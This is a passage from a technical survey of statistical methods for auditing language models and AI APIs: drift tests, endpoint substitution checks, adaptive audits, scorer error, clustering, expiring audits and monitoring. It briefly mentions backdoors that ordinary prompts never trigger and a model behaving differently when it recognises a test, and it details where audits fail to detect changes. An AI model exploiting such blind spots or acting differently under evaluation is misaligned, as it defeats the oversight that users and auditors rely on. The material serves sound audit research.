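2. Multiply the running product by $\big(1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')\big)/e^{\epsilon}$, using the current network $\phi$.
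3. Raise the alarm if the product has reached $1/\alpha$.
4. Otherwise, retrain $\phi$ on all the scores so far and return to step 1.

Step 2 uses a network trained only on earlier prompts, so under the null the numerator has a mean of at most $1+\epsilon$, and $1+\epsilon \le e^{\epsilon}$. Each factor is therefore an e-value, and the false alarm probability is at most $\alpha$ no matter when the auditor stops.

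The acceptable set contains every version within $\epsilon$ of the certified one. If $\Phi$ contained every function bounded by $q$, then $D$ would be $2q$ times the total variation distance, and the set would be one of Huber's total variation neighbourhoods. A smaller family of networks gives smaller distances, and so a larger acceptable set. The auditor knows the certified version, which is the centre of the set, only through samples.

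Richter and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by measuring variation they considered harmless. For toxicity, they used the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, about 0.0038. Five versions of Llama 3, each fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, had all become more toxic, and at low tolerances the test flagged all five in every run of 4,000 samples. The most toxic version, tuned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a comparison model tuned to refuse less. For translation, $\epsilon$ was about 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with and without worked examples in the prompt. The test distinguished Llama 3 from a specialised multilingual model after 100 samples in nearly all of 32 runs.

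With $\epsilon = 0$, the test detected even the mildest removal of Llama 3's safety training in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 samples. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs.

These sample sizes do not carry over to rare behaviour. Suppose the score is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the violation rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. Even with no tolerance and the best possible network, the test needs about 5,700 prompts on average. With the toxicity tolerance of 0.0038, the test cannot be relied on to raise the alarm, because $D$ is always smaller than the total variation distance, which is only 0.002 here. The violation rate could rise to 0.48% and stay within the acceptable set.

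The guarantee on power also has a gap. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects every change outside the tolerance if training makes the logarithm of the product grow, but no training method can achieve this for every such change. Suppose the scorer flags 5% of the certified version's answers and 15% of the current version's. The distance is then almost 0.1, but the best network adds only 0.029 per prompt to the logarithm, before step 2 subtracts $\epsilon$. With a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.05$, the product shrinks, and in most runs the test never raises the alarm.

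The auditor could fix this by scaling the network's output by a factor $c$ between 0 and 1 and dividing by $1+c\epsilon$ instead of $e^{\epsilon}$. The test stays valid, and with a small enough $c$, the logarithm grows for every distance above $\epsilon$.

The experiments would not have exposed the problem, because Richter and colleagues estimated distances from the geometric mean of the betting factors, which is closer to a growth rate than to $D$. Their estimates for two toxic versions kept rising as more prompts were used, up to the full set. A tolerance of 0.0038 therefore describes a different acceptable set at each sample size.

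This test has a composite null and a stated tolerance, so it is closer to a minimax test than the fairness audit is. But it is an alarm test and does not bound the chance of missing an unacceptable version within a given budget. It would also flag a version that had become much less toxic. Richter and colleagues say it is not designed to catch isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger.

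### Which model is the provider serving?

Many companies sell access to the same openly available models, and a customer cannot see which version answers. A provider may *quantize* the model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save money. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 such services, or endpoints, for four of Meta's Llama models. Their basic null hypothesis is that the endpoint's answers have the same distribution as those of the published weights, and the alternative is that the distributions differ in any way.

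The test compares answers to the same prompt character by character. Let $k(z,z')$ be the number of positions at which two answers agree, or zero if the prompts differ. With $z, z'$ drawn from the reference $P$ and $w, w'$ from the endpoint's distribution $Q$, the test statistic estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(w,w')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,w)],$$

which is large if answers agree more within each source than between the two. To find out how large it gets by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the sources many times and recompute it.

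Meta's weights can run at full or half precision, and Gao and colleagues accepted either. Their null hypothesis was that the endpoint matched at least one of these two references, and they rejected it only if both comparisons were significant at the 1% level. This is an intersection–union test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

The audits flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit used 200 or 250 answers and cost less than a dollar. Each endpoint was audited ten times and flagged if at least half the audits rejected the hypothesis that it was faithful. This rule would flag a faithful endpoint at most 2% of the time, even if the audits were strongly dependent. Fewer than one false flag would be expected among 31 endpoints, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11 flags.

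Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. In simulations with 250 answers, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, but its power was much lower against a switch from full to half precision.

Later researchers looked for tests that use fewer resources and for subtler substitutions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses the same null hypothesis of equality with one reference model. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model locally and ranks each of the endpoint's answers among the local model's answers to the same prompt. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The test works only for models whose weights are public, and its designers had not tried it against a provider who knows the method.

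A provider might also divert only some requests to a cheaper model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe the endpoint's answers as a mixture

$$Q_\epsilon = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon R,$$

where $P$ is the advertised model, $R$ the substitute and $\epsilon$ the share of diverted requests. This is Huber's contamination model, except that the contamination is now what the auditor hopes to detect. The null is $\epsilon = 0$ and the alternative is $\epsilon > 0$.

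Their audit, IRIS, asks the endpoint for short random strings, such as 16 coin flips. Language models are bad at this, and each has its own habits. A classifier estimates the probability that a string came from the advertised model, and a string with a very low probability counts as a *tell*. If a substitute produces tells at rate $q$ and the advertised model almost never does, then the number of queries needed to see at least one tell with probability $1-\delta$ is

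$$m = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon q} \right\rceil.$$

Sixty queries give a 95% chance of detecting a substitute with $q = 0.5$ that handles a tenth of requests. To keep the false alarm probability at 5%, the advertised model must produce tells less than once in 1,200 strings. Establishing this takes about 3,600 reference strings with no tells, by the same arithmetic as the zero-violation plan. If no threshold cleanly separates the two models' strings, the number of queries grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$.

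IRIS calculates the number of queries from a pilot study and fixes it before contacting the suspect endpoint. Zhang and colleagues tested it on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 commercial and open models, simulating a provider that diverts 30% of requests. They set aside 54 pairs as indeterminate, many of them closely related models, such as two sizes of the same model. On the other 218, a test with 80 queries averaged 85% power and a 1.7% false alarm rate. Some pairs did worse. For one, the false alarm rate was 56%, and a more careful version of the test reduced it only to 39%.

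IRIS comes closest of these identity checks to guaranteeing its power, because the auditor chooses the smallest share of diverted traffic that matters and the acceptable chance of missing it. But when Zhang and colleagues aimed for 90% power at 30% diversion, the average power was 73%, and only 18% of the usable pairs reached the target. They had calibrated each pair on only about 33 responses.

With 32 queries and a fifth of requests diverted, IRIS gave a diluted stream a more suspicious score than an honest one 99.5% of the time, compared with 63% for an adapted rank-based test. Both tests used IRIS's random strings, whereas the rank-based test normally uses ordinary prompts. In a live audit, Zhang and colleagues compared providers that offered the same open model and found detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs. The problem flagged in 2024 was therefore not temporary, although different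 answers are not necessarily worse.

### Why equality is narrower than acceptability

An equality test, like the old method for generic drugs, has a null hypothesis of no difference, so a small sample makes it easy to pass. Suppose an update raises the assistant's violation rate from 0.1% to 0.3% and changes nothing else. With 250 answers, a perfect scorer and a known reference rate, the best possible test at the 1% level would detect the change only 8% of the time.

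Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test the null hypothesis that a model's outputs have the same distribution before and after a change, such as a reworded prompt or a new model version. They measure how similar the answers are in meaning, within and between the two sets, and compute a p-value with a permutation test. They write that a non-significant result means only that the test detected no shift in meaning by the chosen similarity measure. It does not show that the distributions are the same.

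A large sample creates the opposite problem, because the test will eventually reject equality over harmless differences. If an update halves the assistant's violation rate, the null of equality is false even though the assistant has improved. For coding tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between an endpoint's distance from another version and their difference in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.39$). A flag shows that a provider is serving something different, which may be a breach of contract, but an auditor needs other evidence to call it unsafe.

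Equality with the reference also doesn't show that the reference is acceptable. A provider that faithfully serves a reference model with a 0.3% violation rate satisfies the null. The test helps establish acceptability only if somebody has already certified the reference, and then the auditor needs to show that the current version is close enough to it.

Showing that an update behaves enough like the certified assistant requires a test whose null hypothesis is that the two are too different. Suppose the certified assistant has a violation rate of 0.1%, and an update is unacceptable if it adds 0.2 percentage points or more. With both error probabilities at 5%, the auditor needs roughly 8,000 conversations from each version. A test against a fixed limit needs only 5,000, because the auditor doesn't have to estimate the certified assistant's rate as well.

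### Adaptive audits and their two null hypotheses

Zhou and colleagues worked out what an audit can establish when the auditor chooses each test case in light of the earlier results. Let $V(S)$ be the system's average score on a subgroup $S$ of inputs, and $\mu(S)$ the share of all inputs in that subgroup. A *failure mode* is a subgroup that contains at least a share $\epsilon$ of inputs and scores below a threshold $q$. They define two null hypotheses:

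- The *model's null* is that there is no failure mode: $V(S) \ge q$ for every $S$ with $\mu(S) \ge \epsilon$. The alternative is that at least one exists.
- The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's strategy will find one within a budget of $m$ cases and stay on failing subgroups from then on. If $S_t$ is the subgroup that the strategy selects at step $t$, then for some $\tau \le m$, $V(S_t) < q$ for every $t \ge \tau$. The alternative is that the strategy selects a subgroup with $V(S_t) \ge q$ at step $m$ or later.

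Rejecting the model's null means that the system has failed the audit. Rejecting the auditor's null means that it has passed.

Suppose each answer is scored right or wrong, and the null hypothesis is that the model's accuracy is at least $q = 0.83$ in every subgroup. At each step, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a case from it and multiplies a running product by a likelihood ratio. If the auditor bets that the subgroup's true accuracy is 63%, a wrong answer multiplies the product by 2.18 and a right answer by 0.76. The mean of this factor is at most 1 whenever the accuracy is at least 83%, so the auditor may choose the next subgroup freely and stop at any time. If the bet is right, the product reaches 20 after about 26 cases on average.

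Zhou and colleagues improve this test by letting the auditor estimate the failure rate from earlier cases instead of fixing it in advance. They also let the auditor spread the initial stake over many possible starting times, so that poor bets made during the search do not use up all the capital.

Before the budget is spent, a valid test of the auditor's null cannot pass the system with probability above $\alpha$, so it does no better than a test that ignores the data. If a test exceeded $\alpha$ before step $m$ on a sequence of subgroups for which the audit should end in a pass, it would also exceed $\alpha$ on a second sequence that is identical up to that point but contains only failing subgroups from step $m$ onwards, because the data so far have the same distribution. The auditor's null is true for the second sequence, so the test would reject a true null with probability above $\alpha$,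 which a valid test cannot do.

The auditor therefore starts a second product at step $m$, and this product grows with each right answer. Each right answer can multiply it by at most $1/q$, whatever the bet, so at a threshold of 83% a pass requires at least 17 right answers from step $m$ onwards.

If a system has a failure mode that the auditor's strategy misses, both nulls are false, and a pass is correct only as a statement about the strategy. Zhou and colleagues call a strategy *asymptotically consistent* if, whenever a failure mode exists, the selected subgroups eventually perform below $q$. With such a strategy, exactly one of the two nulls is true in the limit as $m$ grows. If a failure mode exists, consistency makes the auditor's null true. If the auditor's null is true, the strategy has settled on failing subgroups, so the model's null is false.

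This result is asymptotic, but a certificate has to rest on a finite budget. For a system with a failure mode, let $\eta$ be the probability that the strategy selects an adequate subgroup at step $m$ or later. The system then passes with probability at most $\alpha + \eta$. This would be a minimax guarantee if the auditor could bound $\eta$ for every unacceptable system, but consistency alone doesn't provide that bound. The auditor may not even detect that a subgroup exists. If a failure mode contains 5% of inputs, there is a 13% chance that 40 random draws all miss it.

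### What the adaptive audits found

For their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA dataset. They simulated the scores, giving each combination of subject and education level a fixed accuracy. The accuracy threshold was 85%, and a failure mode had to contain at least 5% of inputs. In the faulty systems, accuracy in chemistry ranged from 25–40% in the worst system to 60–77% in the least faulty, while biology and physics stayed at 85% or above. Each audit had to test at least 40 cases before it could pass a system, and could test at most 250.

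An auditor who already knew where the failures were could detect them after 15 to 25 cases. Among the others, adaptive auditors did much better than those who sampled evenly across subjects or fixed their sampling plan beforehand. The version with both improvements had the highest power. The less adaptive auditors often passed faulty systems. Zhou and colleagues note that such a pass is mathematically correct but readers could mistake it for evidence of robustness. When the system had no failure mode, the better auditors needed more cases to pass it, because they kept finding its weakest subgroups.

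The second experiment used real errors. A language model had extracted information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes in 28 categories. Human annotators agreed with it on 88% of the 2,268 items, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% between categories, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. The adaptive auditor started without the categories' accuracies but learned to sample the weaker ones more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and sampling frequency. It again had the highest power of the methods without prior knowledge. Because the system had known weaknesses, this experiment tested how well the audit finds failures but did not test whether a pass can be trusted.

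The clinical data also reveal a problem with the definition of a failure mode. Each category contains only 3.6% of the items, so no single category meets the 5% minimum. The two worst together do, with an accuracy of 63%. But the definition allows any set of inputs, including the set of all items that the system got wrong. If each input determines whether the answer is right, that set makes up 12% of the total and has an accuracy of zero. The model's null could then be true only if the overall error rate were at most 0.85%. To make the null describe a realistic standard, an auditor has to limit the subgroups in advance, for example to combinations of named categories.

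### How the audits compare

The last row of the table is the earlier test that raises an alarm at ten or more violations in 5,000 conversations. It is the only method in the table with guaranteed power at a fixed sample size. The guarantee is possible because the test addresses a much narrower question than the adaptive audit and assumes i.i.d. conversations and an accurate scorer.

| Audit | Null hypothesis | Composite null? | Stated tolerance? | Bound on false alarms? | Guaranteed power against a stated unacceptable set? |
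|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chugg and colleagues | Equal average output for two groups | Yes | No | Yes, at any stopping time | No, only eventual detection |
| Gao and colleagues | Endpoint matches one of two references | Yes, two distributions | No | Yes | No, only power in simulations |
| *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* | Endpoint matches a local model | No | No | Yes | No |
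| Rauba and colleagues | Same outputs before and after a change | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Richter and colleagues | Scores within ε of the certified version | Yes | Yes | Yes, at any stopping time | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | No diverted requests | No | No | Yes, with enough reference data | Partly, for known substitutes and a stated share of requests |
| Zhou and colleagues | No large subgroup below the threshold | Yes | Yes, a threshold and a minimum size | Yes, at any stopping time | Only with a bound on the strategy's chance of missing a failure |
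| Alarm test, 5,000 conversations | Violation rate of 0.1% or less | Yes | Yes | Yes, 3.2% | Yes, 93% for rates of 0.3% or more |

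## Evaluation data that are neither independent nor drawn from known distributions

Real evaluations often lack the independent draws and the accurate scorer that the alarm test assumes. Many reuse a few hundred prompts, use another model as the scorer, and test a system that its provider later changes. Each of these problems undermines the test's guarantee in a different way, and some are much easier to correct.

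### Repeated and related prompts

Suppose the auditor wants to use the plan that allows four violations in about 3,050 answers, but has only 305 prompts and sends each one to the assistant ten times. Some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a violation, so answers to the same prompt tend to agree. The *intra-cluster correlation* $\rho$ measures this agreement. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if all ten always get the same score. With $m$ answers per prompt, an average over $n$ answers is only as precise as an average over

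$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho = 0.3$, the denominator is 3.7 and the 3,050 answers are worth about 824.

The table shows how this affects the certificate, assuming that the prompts are random draws and that their violation rates follow a beta distribution, a standard model for probabilities that vary.

| Correlation ρ | Worth in independent answers | False certificates at 0.3% violations | Certificates at 0.1% violations |
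|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,050 | 5% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 1,605 | 12% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 824 | 23% | 74% |
| 1 | 305 | 40% | 74% |

Clustering makes both errors more likely. At a correlation of 0.3, the auditor can bring the rate of false certificates back below 5% only by allowing no violations, and an assistant with a violation rate of 0.1% then passes just 27% of the time.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that the effective sample size of 824 describes only the variance of an average, so it should not be put into the usual binomial formulas. If no violations are allowed, 824 independent answers would imply an 8.4% chance of a false certificate, whereas the beta model gives 1.9%. Kaur recommends using the beta model directly.

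Asking the same prompts more often hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same prompt, 305 prompts are never worth more than 305/0.3, or about 1,017, independent answers. The auditor can get the equivalent of the full 3,050 independent answers by using 1,129 different prompts with ten answers each.

The auditor also needs a value for $\rho$, but can rarely estimate it from the audit itself. An assistant with a 0.1% violation rate would commit violations on only one or two of the 305 prompts, too few to show how strongly violations cluster. An auditor who can't defend a value can assume the worst case, $\rho = 1$, and count each prompt once. The zero-violation plan then needs 998 different prompts.

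Correlations vary widely between evaluations. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice with about 45 questions for each underlying rule, the correlation between questions about the same rule was about 0.9. This made the whole test equivalent to about 130 independent questions and raised the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that people comparing chatbots in the Arena data hardly ever reuse a prompt, so allowing for clustering left the errors almost unchanged.

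Evan Miller set out the standard correction for language model evaluations in 2024. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Miller computed the standard error from each question's average score and rejected pooling all the answers to repeated questions. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), Miller also recommended clustered standard errors for related questions and a power calculation before the evaluation.

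Later work found that these corrections need more data than many evaluations have. Clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* notes that test sets often draw on only two to ten sources. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal level of 5% wrongly reject 8% to 12% of the time, according to *GYROval*. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on clustered questions, and only those from a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. When violations are rare, a sample may contain none. Its estimated standard error is then zero, clustered or not, and the interval shrinks to a single point.

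### Right on average and right every time

The data in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) show both kinds of clustering. The 544 easy questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The chance of getting a whole family right, with four tries at each of its four variants, averaged only 85.8%.

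OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and got all 16 answers right 92.4% of the time. If its errors had been independent, the second figure would have been only about 70%. Most of that gap comes from repeats of the same question, since the model was right four times out of four on 97.5% of questions, almost the same as its single-try rate. Answers to different variants were much less correlated, with a within-family correlation of 0.09 to 0.20 among the top 12 models. A reworded question therefore improves an estimate of the average much more than another try at the same question.

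An audit policy must also state which of these quantities its limits refer to. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on whole families. A certificate for the average rate is little help to a user who needs the same task done correctly every time.

Readers cannot always work out either quantity from published results. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts but also mentions five responses per prompt. If a prompt counted as harmful when at least one of its responses was, the rate per response could be from 0.24% to 1.2%. Of nine such documents from leading developers, only one gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate, and none described the dependence.

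### A scorer that makes mistakes

A scorer's *sensitivity* is the share of true violations that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other conversations that it leaves unflagged. If the true violation rate is $r$, the share of conversations flagged is

$$f = r\,\text{Se} + (1-r)(1-\text{Sp}).$$

A scorer with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity makes a true violation rate of 0.1% look like 0.59%, and 0.3% look like 0.77%. For the acceptable assistant, at 0.1%, false flags outnumber real ones by more than five to one. The rule that certifies at eight or fewer violations in 5,000 would keep its level but lose its power. It would certify almost no assistants, because even one that never commits a violation gets 25 flags on average.

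An auditor who knew both scoring error rates exactly could raise the cut-off to account for them, and would need about 23,000 conversations to keep both of the test's error probabilities at 5%. In practice, the specificity is uncertain too. If it is really 99.3%, the acceptable assistant appears to have a rate of 0.79%, which is higher than the 0.77% expected from an unacceptable assistant at a specificity of 99.5%. An uncertainty of 0.2 percentage points in specificity is as large as the gap between the limits. Scoring more conversations doesn't help, because it only measures the wrong rate more precisely. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) makes this point about comparisons between two versions of a system.

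The usual remedy is calibration. People label a sample of conversations, the auditor compares their labels with the scorer's to estimate its sensitivity and specificity, and then solves the equation for $r$:

$$\hat r = \frac{f + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}.$$

Uncertainty in both estimates adds to the uncertainty in the result. Measuring the specificity to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 4,800 labelled conversations without violations. With those labels and 23,000 scored conversations, the estimated violation rate still has a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, mostly from uncertainty in the specificity. Producing the labels takes nearly as much effort as having people score the original 5,000 conversations.

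Having people check every conversation that the scorer flags takes much less work. For the acceptable assistant, that is about 30 conversations in 5,000. If the reviewers are right, this removes the false flags and leaves only the missed violations as errors. At 90% sensitivity, an assistant with a true violation rate of 0.3% has an expected confirmed rate of 0.27%, and it passes the eight-violation rule about 8% of the time. Lowering the limit to seven confirmed violations reduces this to about 4%, and an assistant with a true rate of 0.1% still passes 91% of the time.

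The scorer's sensitivity still has to be estimated. If the scorer catches 90 out of 100 known violations, the 95% lower confidence bound on its sensitivity is 84%. A test designed for 84% sensitivity allows only six confirmed violations, which lowers its power to 83%. The bound may be too high 5% of the time, so the total chance of a false certificate could reach about 8%. The estimate also assumes that the known violations resemble the ones this assistant commits, which is hard to check.

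Kelly and colleagues ran a check of this kind on the model that graded their exam. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. The review did not cover answers marked right, so it could not detect wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

Running the same scorer repeatedly is a poor substitute for human labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings. For the most consistent model, doubling the ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

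A scorer can rank two versions of an assistant in the wrong order if it is more accurate on one than on the other. If it is equally accurate on both, it understates the difference but still ranks them correctly. Schultzberg gives an example in which 65% of a new version's answers are good, two percentage points more than the old version's. If the scorer is three points less sensitive to good answers in the new version's style, the new version appears 0.25 points worse. Such a difference in sensitivity could arise when the scorer is a model that favours its own writing. Human labels can correct the error only if they cover both versions.

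### An acceptable set estimated from samples

So far the auditor has written the limits down in advance. Sometimes it is easier to choose examples of harmless variation and measure how much they change the behaviour. Richter and colleagues did this when they set their tolerance from a model's outputs under different sampling settings. An acceptable set built this way is an estimate, and if it is too small, a test may reject good behaviour.

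In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a Llama 3 model whether the statistician RA Fisher was a great man, and it answered yes about 87% of the time. When they wrote "R.A." instead of "RA" and slightly reworded the question, it answered yes 95% of the time. Although this difference is harmless, a test of equality will reject once the sample is large enough.

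Their null hypothesis is therefore that the new prompt's chance of a yes lies within the range produced by equivalent prompts. Nobody knows this range beforehand, so they sample $m$ equivalent prompts and collect $r$ replies to each of these and to the new prompt. The test rejects if the new prompt's share of yes answers differs by more than $\epsilon$ from the share for every one of the $m$ equivalent prompts.

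Suppose the true probabilities for equivalent prompts run from $a$ to $b$. The hardest acceptable case is a new prompt at one end of the range, because the sampled prompts may all lie further in. If the probabilities are spread evenly, the chance of a false rejection is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{\epsilon-\sqrt{\ln r / r}}{b-a}\right)^{m} + \frac{2m}{\sqrt r}$$

for large enough $r$. The first term covers the risk of missing the end of the range, and it shrinks as the auditor samples more prompts. The second covers errors in the estimated shares, and it grows with the number of prompts unless $r$ grows faster than $m^2$. Both terms vanish only in the limit, so the guarantee is asymptotic.

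Acharyya and colleagues report that, even for yes-or-no answers, the bound first fell below their 10% level at two million replies. For one of their runs with a budget of five million, which used 26 prompts and 192,307 replies to each, the formula above still gives 11.9%. In the experiment, the test rarely rejected the change in punctuation and had more power when "eugenicist" replaced "statistician". But the proof assumes that the probabilities are spread evenly, and the estimated ones visibly were not. If equivalent prompts near the end of the range are rare, the sample may miss them far more often than the formula implies.

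An auditor can avoid the problem by estimating the range from one sample, widening it by a margin, and publishing the result as a fixed limit before collecting the test data. The error rates then hold exactly for the published limit, though whether that limit is right remains a separate question. For a certifying test, the margin should narrow the range instead, because an acceptable set that is too wide lets bad assistants pass.

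### Prompts chosen by hand

Many safety tests consist of prompts that experts wrote or collected because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Such a list is not a random sample, so its violation rate does not estimate the rate in use. Kaur shows that an assistant will nearly always get a clean result if it misbehaves only on a kind of prompt that is almost absent from the test but makes up most of its real traffic. This remains true however many prompts of the tested kind the auditor adds. Without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result places no upper limit on the rate of harm in use, and the chance of a false certificate can be close to 100%.

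Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use. The test prompts may well resemble real attacks, but there is no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

A test may be harder than ordinary use, which would make its violation rate a safe upper bound on the rate in ordinary use, but people are poor judges of what is hard for a model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the types of question on which people did best tended to be those on which models did worst, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The exam includes only questions that at least one model in a reference group had failed, so a 3% error rate on it does not mean that a model gets 3% of easy questions wrong.

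If the auditor samples real conversations at random from the month's log, each with the same chance of selection, the sample gives an estimate of that month's violation rate, whatever the users asked. The auditor can also sample riskier conversations more heavily, as long as the chances of selection are known. Suppose the overall violation rate is 0.1% and an automatic filter finds 2% of conversations that contain 80% of the violations. Drawing a fifth of the sample from that 2%, and weighting the results by the chances of selection, gives an estimate with about a third of the variance of an equal-probability sample of the same size.

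Hand-picked prompts are still useful because even a perfect sample of last month's traffic contains no examples of an attack that nobody has tried yet. Any violation they uncover is real. A failed attack can also count as evidence if the auditor treats the whole attempt as one observation, even when it consists of a hundred prompts, each adapted to the previous answer. In Kaur's example, a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a failure is nine times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If the team instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure is only 1.5 times as probable for a safe model. To measure these success rates, the auditor needs reference models known to be safe or unsafe. The auditor also has to assume that the audited model doesn't behave differently because it recognises the test.

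### Audit results that expire

An audit's error bound covers only the version of the assistant that produced the sample. Suppose an audit samples 5,000 conversations from an assistant with a violation rate of 0.1%, and an update a week later triples that rate. The assistant, now unacceptable, has a 93% chance of holding a certificate, although the audit's bound on that chance was 3.7%.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how long audit results for commercial models last. The models decided how much to invest in a start-up based on a pitch that varied only in the founder's name and university. Three of the four models audited in September 2025 could not be audited again a year later, because their providers had retired two and a hosting company had withdrawn the third from the service used for the audit.

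The fourth model, a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. Facchini sent it the same prompts, and its pattern of bias had changed ($p = 0.005$ in a joint test of nine effects). A preference for French names over white American ones had disappeared, and the advantage of an elite university had shrunk by about a fifth. A repeat five weeks later showed no further detectable change. The 2025 records do not show which version the provider actually served, so the cause is unknown.

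The individual effects also show why clustering matters. Each audit made 5,400 calls but used only 36 founder names. When Facchini treated the calls as independent, the smaller advantage for elite universities was statistically significant (corrected p = 0.029). With the founder name as the unit of analysis, the p-value was 0.585. Only the joint test supports the claim of change at the founder-name level.

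Every model in the study favoured founders from elite universities, but the size and form of the preference changed when retired models were replaced. DeepSeek's older model gave these founders larger sums, while its successor mainly funded them more often. An old audit could therefore still indicate the direction of a bias but be useless for checking whether the bias stays within a numerical limit.

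Under New York's Local Law 144, an audit is valid for up to a year. The providers that Facchini examined promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model. In the two cases where promised and actual notice could be compared, they gave three months instead of six. Facchini proposes that every response identify the model version that produced it, and that a change of model trigger a new audit.

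The auditor can also approve some updates in advance. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), the provider gives the auditor independent samples labelled by the current model and declares a class of models that it might switch to. The auditor estimates a measure of the current model's fairness, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates, and returns the models in the class that would preserve it. The provider can then switch among those models without invalidating the result. Ajarra and Basu prove that this is possible for any finite class.

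The guarantee does not cover models outside the declared class. It therefore suits a lender choosing among a few scoring rules better than a company that rents a language model, because the company usually cannot list its supplier's future versions.

### Monitoring after the audit

When nobody can say in advance what will change, the auditor can keep sampling, but the betting tests described earlier need one adjustment. Suppose the auditor wants to detect a rise in the violation rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, and multiplies a running product by 3 for each violation and by 0.998 for each clean conversation. While the rate stays at 0.1%, the product shrinks. If the rate rose to 0.3% after 50,000 conversations, the product would take about 35,000 more conversations just to return to 1.

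Monitoring methods solve this by adding a fresh unit of money before every bet:

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})\,E_t, \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

Here $E_t$ is the factor for conversation $t$. Because each factor has a mean of at most 1 for an acceptable assistant, the average capital when the alarm sounds is at most the average number of units added. If the alarm sounds at $M_t \ge 100{,}000$, an acceptable assistant therefore runs for at least 100,000 scored conversations on average before a false alarm. A rise to 0.3% would set off the alarm after roughly 3,000 conversations.

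This is a weaker guarantee than a significance level. A monitor that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, and the method controls only the average time until that happens. A month without an alarm does not establish that the assistant is acceptable, because the delay in detecting a change depends on its size, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.12% might go unnoticed for a very long time.

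*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to changes that nobody has specified. The monitor learns from past text which feature seems to be shifting, bets on it, and compares each new text with a fixed calibration set from before any change. On three real data sets, including notes from an AI scribe in a clinic, these monitors detected shifts faster than monitors that used a fixed measure. The observations must be independent, and the bound on false alarms holds only in the limit of a large calibration set, although 30 examples were enough in the experiments.

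A calibration set of thirty would be too small for rare violations. If the assistant's violation rate is 0.1%, a set of that size contains no violations 97% of the time, so every later violation would look like a change. A monitor that staked half its capital on more violations would then give a false alarm after roughly 9,000 conversations instead of 100,000. Using the written limit of 0.1% as the reference avoids this, because the factors of 3 and 0.998 have a mean of at most 1 at every rate up to the limit.

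A monitor can also miss a change because it collects data on only some updates. Schultzberg studies companies that release an update without a live experiment if the update scores well enough on an automated evaluation. The company uses past releases to estimate how evaluation scores relate to results for users, then sets a threshold that keeps the risk of a harmful release at or below 10%. Once the rule is in force, the company measures user results only for updates that score below the threshold. If high scores stop predicting better results, the data it still collects may be distributed exactly as before, in which case no test of those data can detect the problem.

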